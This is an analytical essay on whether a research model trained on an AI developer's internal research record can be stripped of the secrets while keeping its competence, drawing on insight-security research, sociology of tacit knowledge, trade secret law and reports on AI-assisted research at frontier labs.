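# Can an AI model's research competence be separated from the secrets it was trained on?

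## What does the argument say, and what are its steps?

Companies that develop large AI systems have *research secrets*: unpublished knowledge that helps them build better systems, whether a technique, a result or a lesson from failed experiments. These developers also use their own models to do research. To make a model good at research, a developer can train it on the company's *research record*: the code, logs, results, notes and discussions that its experiments leave behind. The argument examined here is that the developer cannot then remove the secrets and still have a model that is good at research, because the model holds the developer's methods as judgement and habit, which nobody can list the way they could list documents.

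The argument leans on how training works. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and its *weights*, often many billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. In training, a program feeds the model text, checks what actually came next, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual continuation more probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

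where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the next piece of text, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Another method, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt tasks and raises the probability of the moves that scored well. A developer could use either on its record, by having the model predict old laboratory notes or by setting it old research problems whose outcome the laboratory knows. Neither method files a document at an address inside the model. One log shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and each weight ends up as the sum of shifts from a vast number of documents. (Models do memorise some passages word for word, so this is no guarantee that facts dissolve.)

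The *need-to-know rule* used in security practice, by contrast, assumes that someone can list the secrets and withhold each one separately. Under this rule, each person or system gets only the secrets its task requires. For example, the engineer who keeps the computing cluster running needs tonight's configuration file but not the memo that explains why the laboratory chose those settings.

### What counts as a secret

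*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines the algorithmic insights that would go on such a list as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. Some concern the training of the base model (architectures, discoveries about how performance grows with scale, strategies for cleaning and selecting data), some concern what a developer does to the model after that, and some concern running the finished model cheaply and well. The definition covers practical implementations as well as ideas, and in general any know-how that would meaningfully speed up a third party who obtained it. The study cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level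 of language-model performance about every eight months.

The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. Excluding weights makes practical sense because a developer can keep them on a guarded server, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Stolen weights also give a thief only one model, though it is usable at once, while a stolen insight helps build every later model.

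But the boundary between weights and insights is not sharp, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. They list model weights, along with codebases and researchers' minds, among the places where an insight may be found, and note in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A model trained on the research record would fall on both sides of the boundary. A thief could run the file the same day and, if the argument is right, use it to build successors. The study allows that a developer might reasonably guard its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its insights only at the second. Those choices are hard to make separately for such a model, because anyone who gets the file gets both the weights and the insights.

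### An invented laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory trains language models on web pages, code and scientific papers and wants to find the best mix of the three. It runs 1,000 experiments, each of which trains a small model on altered data and measures whether its errors fall. The researchers change the share of code in 300 experiments, and errors fall in 30 of them. They change the order of the sources during training in another 500, and errors fall in 5. They change how strictly they filter out repeated pages in the remaining 200, and errors fall in 5. The laboratory ends up with 40 successes, 960 failures and a best ratio, such as 60 parts web pages to 25 parts code to 15 parts papers. It then trains a research model on the whole record.

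The model may store the ratio as *declarative knowledge*, or knowledge of facts. This kind of knowledge can be put into words, so when a user asks for the ratio, the model prints three numbers.

It may also keep a *prior*, meaning what a researcher or model expects of an experiment before anyone runs it. Here the prior is that changes of order succeed about once in 100 tries and changes in the share of code about once in 10. (For a model, "expects" means only that it ranks some proposals above others, or gives a low probability to text that reports success.) A prior like this saves money by reducing the number of runs needed. A newcomer who picks among the three kinds of change at random succeeds with probability $(0.10 + 0.01 + 0.025)/3 = 0.045$ and so needs about 22 runs per improvement, while someone who knows to vary the code share needs 10.

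Finally, there is *procedural knowledge*, which is knowing how to do something and shows in what people do. Suppose several early gains vanished once the researchers removed training pages that overlapped with the test. They now check for overlap before doing anything else, and their logs start with that check. A model trained on the logs will tend to run that check first too, even if the reason isn't in any memo. Priors and procedures like these make up much of what researchers call *research taste*, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and interpreting results.

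Under the need-to-know rule, the ratio can be removed by searching the logs for it and deleting it before training, though this may be tedious. The prior is harder to remove because no single log contains it. Deleting one failed experiment on ordering changes the success rate from 5 in 500 to 5 in 499. Deleting a hundred failures changes it to 5 in 400, which still supports the same advice. Deleting all 500 logs would remove the prior, but the model could then no longer help anyone avoid the wasted runs.

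In this toy laboratory, a security officer could simply add "changes of order help about once in 100 tries" to the list. But the argument holds only if real records yield expectations that are too numerous, and depend on too many conditions, for anyone to write out. For instance, order might matter only for small models with a high share of code and little filtering. Whether real records yield such expectations is a question of fact that the toy example cannot settle.

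Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect, and two more, transferability and shelf life, that affect its value to a thief. In the invented case, the ratio differs greatly from the rest on these properties.

| Property | What it concerns | The best ratio | The prior and the procedure, once in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much there is to copy | Three numbers, which anyone can memorise | 1,000 logs' worth of lessons in one file of weights |
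| Access | Who needs it for their work | The few people who set up large training runs | Everyone who plans experiments with the model |
| Medium and location | Where it lives | Configuration files and notes | Researchers' habits and the model's weights |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it | Hardly, from the finished product | Partly, from the experiments the model proposes |
| Transferability | Whether it works elsewhere | Poorly, since new sources need a new ratio | Probably better |
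| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | Until the data change | Probably longer |

In the RAND study, size is a kind of protection, because a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is harder to steal than a trick that fits into two sentences. Training a model on the record removes much of that protection, since it puts that material into something a user can question.

### The steps

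The argument as it stands below is an assembly from several literatures: studies of human laboratories, trade secret law, the psychology and philosophy of skill, and experiments on language models. The RAND study supplies the security vocabulary and the observation that insights can live in minds and in weights. In order, the steps are:

1. Much of what a laboratory learns consists of unwritten lessons, many of them from failures.
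2. Training on the research record turns these lessons into dispositions, that is, into what the model expects and which experiment it proposes.
3. Those dispositions are the model's research competence beyond the public level.
4. So nobody can remove the secrets while the competence stays.

The first premise concerns *tacit knowledge*, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Its support comes mainly from studies of human laboratories. The premise fits a little awkwardly with the next step, in which a model learns from written records. The two steps are compatible only if records can show lessons without stating them. In the invented laboratory, no one wrote "don't bother with ordering", but the logs show 495 failures and, presumably, researchers who tried it less and less. A lesson that passed between two people in a corridor and left no such trace never reaches the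 model. The argument therefore covers only the part of a laboratory's tacit knowledge that shows in its records.

The claim about dispositions could also be false. A model might memorise the results without learning any judgement from them, or learn only the style of the notes. Models can evidently acquire some research judgement. According to gentic.news's summary of figures from the AI developer Anthropic, by April 2026 the best model's choice of next step beat the human's 64% of the time on past research sessions at the company. We cannot tell from this figure which training material the judgement came from.

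The argument depends mainly on step 3. Let $C(P)$ be the research competence of a model trained on public material, and $C(P+R)$ that of the same model trained on the research record as well. Step 3 is the claim that the difference $C(P+R) - C(P)$ consists of dispositions. The difference might instead consist largely of facts, namely the ratio and a few hundred findings like it, in which case a patient censor could find most of the secrets. The RAND study gives this possibility some support. It stresses that some of the most transformative insights, such as the attention mechanism in the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. Secrets that compact could also be put on a list. The argument therefore applies, at most, to what is left after the compact insights, and it would take evidence to show that most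 of the value lies there.

The conclusion follows if the same dispositions are both the secret and the competence, but the four steps don't show that the dispositions are secret. A disposition can come from secret experiments without being a secret itself. For example, any careful statistician would recommend checking for overlap with the test set, and a rival who saw the model do it would learn nothing. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the dispositions would help a rival who obtained them, and that the rival could not easily have had them otherwise.

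### A weak form and a strong form

Even with that premise, the argument's conclusion is about removing the secrets, which is only one way to protect them. People can easily confuse a claim about removal with a claim about protection in general.

The *weak form* is that the secrets in a trained model cannot be listed and removed item by item. A successful audit would refute it. Auditors would take a model trained on a known research record, list the secrets, remove each one, and give the edited model to an outside team. If the team learns no more about the laboratory's methods than it would from a model that never saw the record, the list was complete. If the edited model has lost the ratio but still steers the team away from experiments on ordering, the list was incomplete. The audit does not test competence, so it could refute the weak form even if it left the model no better than a public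 one, though that result would be little use to the developer.

The *strong form* is the claim that no method can protect the secrets while keeping the competence they gave. In the notation above, every method that cuts leakage to the level of the public model also cuts competence to about $C(P)$. One working method would refute this claim, but failed methods can't prove it, however many there are. Whether the claim holds also depends on what counts as protection. If a developer may keep the whole model in a guarded building and let only fully cleared staff use it, the strong form is almost trivially false, just as a laboratory can more or less keep the secrets its staff know. The strong form becomes a serious claim when someone without a right to the secrets is supposed to benefit from the competence, such as a customer, a contractor, or another team in the company.

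That last case matters because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle of insight security. They say developers should limit where complete insights are kept and who can reach them. A single model trained on the whole record and open to every researcher goes against that principle, whichever form of the argument is true.

### What developers have said

AI already does a large share of the research work at two leading developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announces an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. On this account, though, research taste still comes mostly from people, who set the priorities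 and judge which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figures use a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). "Led" (AL4) means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large chunks under close direction, and none was at AL5. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace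 of progress. Anthropic bases this determination on the models it expects rather than on those it has observed.

An episode the same month showed how much these companies value their research secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. Its main estimate is that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement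 quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk handing others "a roadmap". Anthropic was applying the need-to-know rule to items that somebody could list, and METR provides a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

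Both companies have an obvious motive to train models on their own research records, but none of this establishes that either does. OpenAI's post doesn't mention it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, to build its index, but that was to measure how much work the model does. Neither Mint's account nor Raj's mentions training on those records.

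## What do studies of human laboratories show about knowledge that is not written down?

The first step of the argument, that much of what a laboratory learns stays unwritten, goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick a friend's face out of a large crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by letting witnesses choose noses and mouths from a collection of pictures. He didn't think this refuted his claim, because witnesses still can't say how they match a remembered nose to a picture.

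Polanyi did not just mean that people leave things out. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he argued that skilled people rely on details they aren't attending to, so that a pianist who starts watching her own fingers tends to stumble. He also worked out the rule that cyclists obey when they steer into a fall to stay upright. In modern notation it is roughly

$$\kappa = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path, $\theta$ the angle of lean, $v$ the speed and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean needs a quarter of the curvature. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. (The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had earlier drawn a similar line between knowing how and knowing that.)

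The word "tacit" therefore covers both knowledge that nobody can state and skills that somebody can describe but nobody can learn from the description. A description is enough for a security officer who wants a list of secrets, but a rival who steals the list needs to be able to learn the skills from it.

### Copying a laser

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) is a sociologist's study of how the TEA laser spread from laboratory to laboratory. The laser runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968 but did not announce it until 1970 because the design was classified. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

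In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He asked each laboratory for the names of others, then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looking through grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original work. These checks found no other laboratories. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He could easily judge whether a laboratory had succeeded, because the laser either worked or didn't.

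Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve main transfers he mapped, four involved somebody moving for a longer period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

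Scientists withheld some of this knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. This let them appear open while still withholding information, because visitors rarely knew what to ask.

Sometimes the people who had a working laser did not know what made it work. A Canadian scientist found that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought insignificant. In one design the electrodes had to be curved, and the source laboratory supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used aluminium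 banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case.

These examples support the first step less than they seem to. The lessons that the electrodes needn't be precise and that the transformer should be checked were valuable and unwritten, but anyone could have written them down once somebody had noticed them. Collins showed that the existing documents were not enough to build the laser, but a fuller one might have been. He allows that a laboratory might succeed from published sources or reinvent the device without them. He also says that the case probably suits his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and the knowledge was embodied in visible objects.

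### Twenty years for a sapphire measurement

Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes a much slower transfer. The quality factor $Q$ of a material measures how long it rings after somebody strikes it. On the standard definition, a vibration of frequency $f$ dies away as

$$A(t) = A_0\, e^{-\pi f t / Q}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting amplitude. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University claimed to have measured values in sapphire of up to $4 \times 10^8$ at room temperature. For a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, the formula then gives 53 minutes for the amplitude to fall to 37% of where it started. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about $5 \times 10^7$, or under 7 minutes, though groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. They wanted to know because designers of gravitational-wave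 detectors needed mirrors that ring for a long time.

To measure $Q$, the experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration fade. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the result too low. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Working alone on a piece of Russian sapphire, the Glasgow group tried 20 suspensions over three weeks and reached only $2 \times 10^7$. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and the group passed $10^8$ after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in a week. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement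 at Stanford without any Russian present.

The Glasgow group learned from watching Checkhov to use a much shorter suspension, and fine Chinese silk thread instead of steel piano wire. They also learned to halve the two and a half hours they spent pumping out the chamber before each run, since a poorer vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. They said that, above all, they learned patience. They used to accept a value that came up several times in a morning, while Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result.

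Some of this was in print. The Moscow group's book has a diagram that shows a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. The book also states that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important at the points of contact. It doesn't give an amount, though, and one Glasgow experimenter told Collins that too much fat makes the crystal wobble and too little makes the thread stick. The experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band of grease. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear.

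Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, but it also had other causes. After the Cold War, Western physicists knew few of their Russian colleagues and couldn't easily tell whether to trust them, and some wondered whether the Russians had special crystals from military work. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication with a tungsten wire, so personal contact wasn't strictly necessary.

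The Glasgow notebooks matter more to the argument about AI than the Moscow book does. They record details such as a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease", made because some people's skin grease worked better than others'. No journal would print that, but it was written down. If the notebook lists each suspension with the value it gave, as it presumably does, a reader could learn whose grease to use from the notebook alone.

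Collins suggests that papers should also report how hard an experiment was, for instance that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about 7. Computer logs record such figures automatically. The documents that failed in these two studies were mostly written for outsiders, whereas a developer's research record also includes the code and logs of each run. That record may well contain a good deal of the kind of knowledge that Collins's physicists had to travel to get.

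### Could weapons designers lose the skill?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge can disappear. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been "uninvented", and building them again would be closer to inventing than to copying. The article draws on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the histories of other countries' programmes. MacKenzie (1996) reprints it in *Knowing Machines*.

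The Los Alamos physicists badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. A plan that autumn called for 43 people, including five secretaries. The idea of the bomb was essentially in place by early 1943, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

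This gap is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it looks. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. The worst crisis came in 1944, when the staff found that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that spontaneously emitted neutrons at a much higher rate, which meant the planned plutonium gun would probably have fizzled. Nobody knew that rate in 1943, but it is a number that anyone can write down, so not knowing it was ordinary ignorance and had little to do with tacit skill.

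The spread of the bomb to other countries is better evidence, because it comes closer to theft. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier his attempt at a comprehensive description of the bomb, with a detailed diagram. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi find that both were more like reinvention than copying. They call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive. They also say that a newcomer can learn from earlier programmes how hard the task is and can use skills from civilian nuclear power or other weapons, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude bomb.

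Since then the United States has tried to maintain its weapons without testing them, which is a partial trial of their prediction. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the agency responsible for the arsenal, says that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. Gusterson (2005) describes how hard it is to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s after decades in filing cabinets, which suggests that records can outlast the people who knew how to read them.

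The laboratories, however, seem to have found replacements for some of the lost practice. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion have helped them train a new generation of scientists. Senior managers still say that confidence in the stockpile ultimately depends on expert judgement. No interruption has yet lasted the roughly two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, so their boldest claim remains untested.

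### What could a model learn from logs?

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid for social reasons, such as secrecy, or because people don't realise what others need to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is in the body. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how close to stand to a stranger, belongs to a community, and people learn it by living in that community.

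A model could learn much of the relational kind from logs, because researchers write down freely for each other what they hide from rivals, and the model trains on those internal records. It can also pick up habits that no one has recognised as important. If every successful run in the record starts with the same setting, the model will tend to propose that setting, just as a visitor to Glasgow might copy a way of tying the thread. But it can't pick up a shared habit that nobody mentioned or logged.

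Written records mostly fail to capture somatic knowledge, such as how a properly greased thread feels. But this kind of knowledge probably matters little in AI research, where most of the apparatus is code and the log can hold an exact copy of it. The nearest equivalent may be a researcher's ability to recognize when a training curve is about to go wrong, and the log will often hold both the curve's values and the time at which the researcher stopped the run.

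Collective knowledge is the most disputed of the three. Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is more like "learning a language or culture" than like passing on separate bits of information. In the sapphire paper he had used the ability to form acceptable sentences as an example of what people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now form acceptable sentences after training mostly on text, so at least the outward performance doesn't require living among speakers. Even if the model hasn't joined any community, that hardly matters to a developer worried about secrets, because a rival would be happy with the performance.

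A laboratory's collective knowledge might include its sense of when a result is convincing and when to give up on an idea. Written reviews and arguments would show some of this, but only as it stood when the model's training ended, and a community's standards change over time.

This division is a problem for the argument, which needs lessons that are secret and that nobody can list. Relational knowledge is the most likely to be secret, but people could mostly have written it down. Collective knowledge is the hardest to write down, but much of it belongs to the whole field, so rivals already have it. The sapphire case fits this pattern. Collins found that no knowledge of the deepest, language-like sort seemed to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. Glasgow lacked the silk, the short thread, the grease and the patience.

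The argument can still hold if a laboratory's culture differs from the field's, or if its relational lessons are so many, and depend on so many conditions, that nobody could list them in practice. The second possibility depends partly on how much effort it would take to list them.

### Too expensive to write down?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue, against writers like Polanyi and Collins, that most knowledge people call tacit is merely uncodified. People could write it down but don't, because doing so takes time and money. They add that sometimes a written rule exists, but experts have absorbed it so thoroughly that they no longer mention it, which makes their shared knowledge look more mysterious than it is.

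Roughly, a lesson is worth writing down when

$$N b > c$$

where $N$ is the number of people who will use the note, $b$ is what it saves each of them and $c$ is the cost of working the lesson out and wording it. In the invented laboratory, a two-line note that tells newcomers to vary the share of code saves each of them about 12 runs per improvement, so it is obviously worth writing. A lesson about the few conditions under which order matters takes many more runs to establish and will help far fewer people, so it probably stays unwritten.

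If the economists are right, the unwritten part of a research record consists largely of many conditional lessons of this kind, each rarely needed. Listing them would then be possible but not worth the effort. This distinction may matter little to a security officer today, but the effort required can change. Some developers already write know-how into files for AI agents, and a model that could put its own lessons into words would reduce $c$ further.

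One answer to the economists is that knowledge often went unwritten for reasons other than cost. Writing that the electrodes could be rough would have taken the laser builders almost no effort. Some kept quiet because they were competing, and others didn't know there was anything to say. Money for documentation doesn't help in the second case, at least until somebody compares two laboratories and notices the difference.

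Written rules also need a skilled reader. Collins gives the example of the letter $x$ in algebra, which means the same thing whether it is written in chalk or ink but can mean different things in different equations. A list of rules for its use grows until it resembles a list of every past use, which doesn't show a reader how to interpret the next one. He also mentions a later article on the TEA laser that gave scale drawings, a way to make the special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. When one American university laboratory set out to follow the article, it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes out of graphite instead of aluminium.

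This second answer is a good reply to the claim that documents can replace people, but it gives less support to the argument about models. Someone removing a lesson from a model must be able to identify it but doesn't need to be able to teach it. For example, "they use just enough grease" could go on a list of secrets even though it would be useless as an instruction.

But the economists' reply is also limited, because writing a lesson down copies it without removing the original. Checkhov could have dictated everything he knew and kept his skill. Even a complete list of what a model has learned would therefore be only half of what the weak form denies is possible, because someone would still have to remove each item.

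### People and files

MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and transfer impersonally, for instance in computer files. Tacit knowledge, on their definition, is knowledge that people haven't stated and that is hard to transfer without them. For human skills these two properties usually go together, but a trained model's knowledge has only the first. Nobody can open the file of weights and read what the model learned, yet anyone with access can copy the file exactly.

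All three studies are about know-how that is slow and difficult to pass between people, which gave its owners some protection without any effort on their part. Fuchs could hand over a diagram but not the working experience of Los Alamos. A thief who copied a research model's weights would get whatever skill the model has, all at once. The copy would keep that skill without practice or trained successors, though its knowledge would go out of date.

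The closest parallel to model theft in the laser study is a British laboratory that bought a TEA laser from a manufacturer. Two Canadian firms had begun to make the lasers, and the laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. It then had a working laser but still lacked the skill to build one. Unlike a laser, a stolen research model could, if the argument is right, give the thief something like advice on how to build the next one.

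People who tried to build a TEA laser failed when their informant had all the details but had never built one. Similarly, a model that has only predicted the text of old logs has read about many experiments but run none. An exact copy of that model contains only what the original learned, so if the original learned only the details, a stolen copy will help its users no more than the informant helped the laser builders.

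## How do courts tell an employee's skill from an employer's secret?

An engineer who changes jobs takes her judgement with her, including any part that came from her old employer's secrets. Courts in England and the United States have long had to decide what she may do with it. Their basic rule is that a worker's general knowledge, skill and experience are not the employer's trade secrets, even if she gained them at the employer's expense.

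Not every research secret is legally a trade secret. To win a trade secret case under US federal law, a company must identify the information, show that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and prove that the information has economic value because the public doesn't know it, according to Anadolu, a Turkish news agency. The company must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly, for instance through theft or a breach of confidence.

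Judges have given several reasons for protecting a worker's skill. People have to earn a living, usually in the one trade they know, and they can't leave their memories with the old employer. They brought some of their skill to the job or developed it through their own effort. The public also gains when skilled people can join rival firms or start new ones.

According to the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, courts weigh whether the information is peculiar to one firm or common in the trade, how much the employer and the worker each contributed to it, and whether competitors have tried and failed to work it out. Leaving with documents counts against the worker. But courts hesitate to protect information so much a part of her experience that she couldn't get a job matching her qualifications without using it.

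Suppose a researcher leaves the invented laboratory for a rival. A court would probably treat the best ratio of web pages, code and papers as a secret, even if she had only memorised it. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that insurance agents had no more right to client information they had memorised than to information they had taken in writing. Her sense that changing the order rarely helps is a harder case. The laboratory paid for the 500 runs that taught her this, and rivals may not know it, which favours the employer. But she may be unable to plan an experiment without drawing on it.

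### When skill and secret are entangled

In the English case *Faccenda Chicken v. Fowler* (1986), a sales manager named Fowler had set up a business for his employer, Faccenda, selling fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left, started a competing van business in the same area, and hired eight of his former colleagues. None of them had signed an agreement not to compete. Faccenda complained that they were using its customers' names, its routes and delivery times, and each customer's usual orders and prices.

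The Court of Appeal ruled for Fowler. It considered whether the job routinely involved confidential material, what kind of information was in dispute, whether the employer had stressed that it was secret, and whether the worker could easily separate it from information he was free to use. Prices can be a trade secret in some circumstances, but Faccenda's salesmen had learned them together with names and routes that nobody could reasonably call secret, and they had needed all of it to do their work. The court therefore treated the difficulty of separating the information as a reason to let the workers use it.

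In *SI Handling Systems v. Heisley* (1985), a US federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law went partly the other way. Former SI employees had developed a rival to the company's Cartrac system, in which a spinning tube drives small cars along a factory track. The judges went through SI's claimed secrets one by one. They accepted some, including its costing and pricing information, rejected others, and sent the injunction back to the lower court.

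Judge Adams agreed with the result but wrote separately about know-how. In his view, the distinction between skill and secret fails when a worker's skill is inextricably related to the information that gives the employer its advantage. The court must then weigh the employer's investment against the worker's freedom, and he thought Pennsylvania's courts had tended to favour the worker.

This is close to the argument about AI models' research competence, and it comes from a judge with no stake in AI. But Adams was describing a legal test that stops working. A judge who declines to separate skill from secret may think it impossible, or may just think it would cost too much or be unfair to the worker. The same case also shows that a good part of a company's know-how can be listed, since the court worked through such a list.

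### Deciding who may use it

Courts can settle such disputes without deciding which parts of an employee's knowledge are skill and which are secrets. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania let a chemist use cleaning-product formulas at a new firm because he had developed them himself in his old job. The old employer had not disclosed them to him in confidence, so he had no duty to keep them secret.

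In *Waymo v. Uber* (2017), a dispute over self-driving cars, the judge instead limited the work an engineer could do. Waymo accused him of downloading over 14,000 files before he left. The judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep him away from all work on lidar, a laser sensor. This protected the secrets, and no one had to work out which of his ideas about lidar had come from Waymo, but Uber also lost the use of whatever ordinary skill he had in that field.

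A federal law of 2016 restricts orders of this kind. A court may not stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it sets must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and not merely on what the person knows. (Some state courts do bar people from jobs under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which California rejects.)

*The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019), by the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy, criticises how courts apply the skill rule. The paradox is that trade secret law encourages employers to share secrets with their staff, while the skill rule lets staff keep what they learn on the job. Some courts avoid the problem by counting knowledge as general only if it is already known in the industry. Hrdy objects that such knowledge was never a trade secret, so on this reading the rule gives employees no extra protection. She argues that the rule should also let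 employees use some knowledge that competitors lack.

If Hrdy is right, the researcher might be entitled to take her sense about ordering to a rival, even though it is secret and valuable. On the narrower reading, she would have to leave it behind, which she can't do. Employers can fairly reply that a broad rule gives them a reason to tell their staff less. The choice between the two readings depends on how much freedom the law should give workers, not on how her mind stores the lesson.

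Courts rely on outward evidence to decide whether somebody used a secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), in which a self-driving car company accused former executives of taking its source code to a new firm. WeRide's expert said nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities that the new firm showed ten weeks after one of the executives left WeRide. The new firm had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, a position that WeRide's code required and most competitors didn't use. The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

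The firm thinks such inferences will be harder to draw about AI models, because AI companies release new capabilities all the time and even the builders can't fully trace how an input shaped a model. A plaintiff also has to identify its secret with some precision. Beck Reed Riden cites the legal scholar John Villasenor, who says a company that doesn't understand an algorithm can't simply claim whatever the algorithm is doing as its secret. A developer would therefore have trouble even bringing a claim if its secrets really were dispositions that couldn't be listed.

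### Apple's case against OpenAI

A current lawsuit raises the question of what happens when an AI system learns from a secret. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, in federal court in San Jose, California (*Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract*, 2026). The case is about consumer devices, not methods for training models. No court has decided whether Apple's allegations are true.

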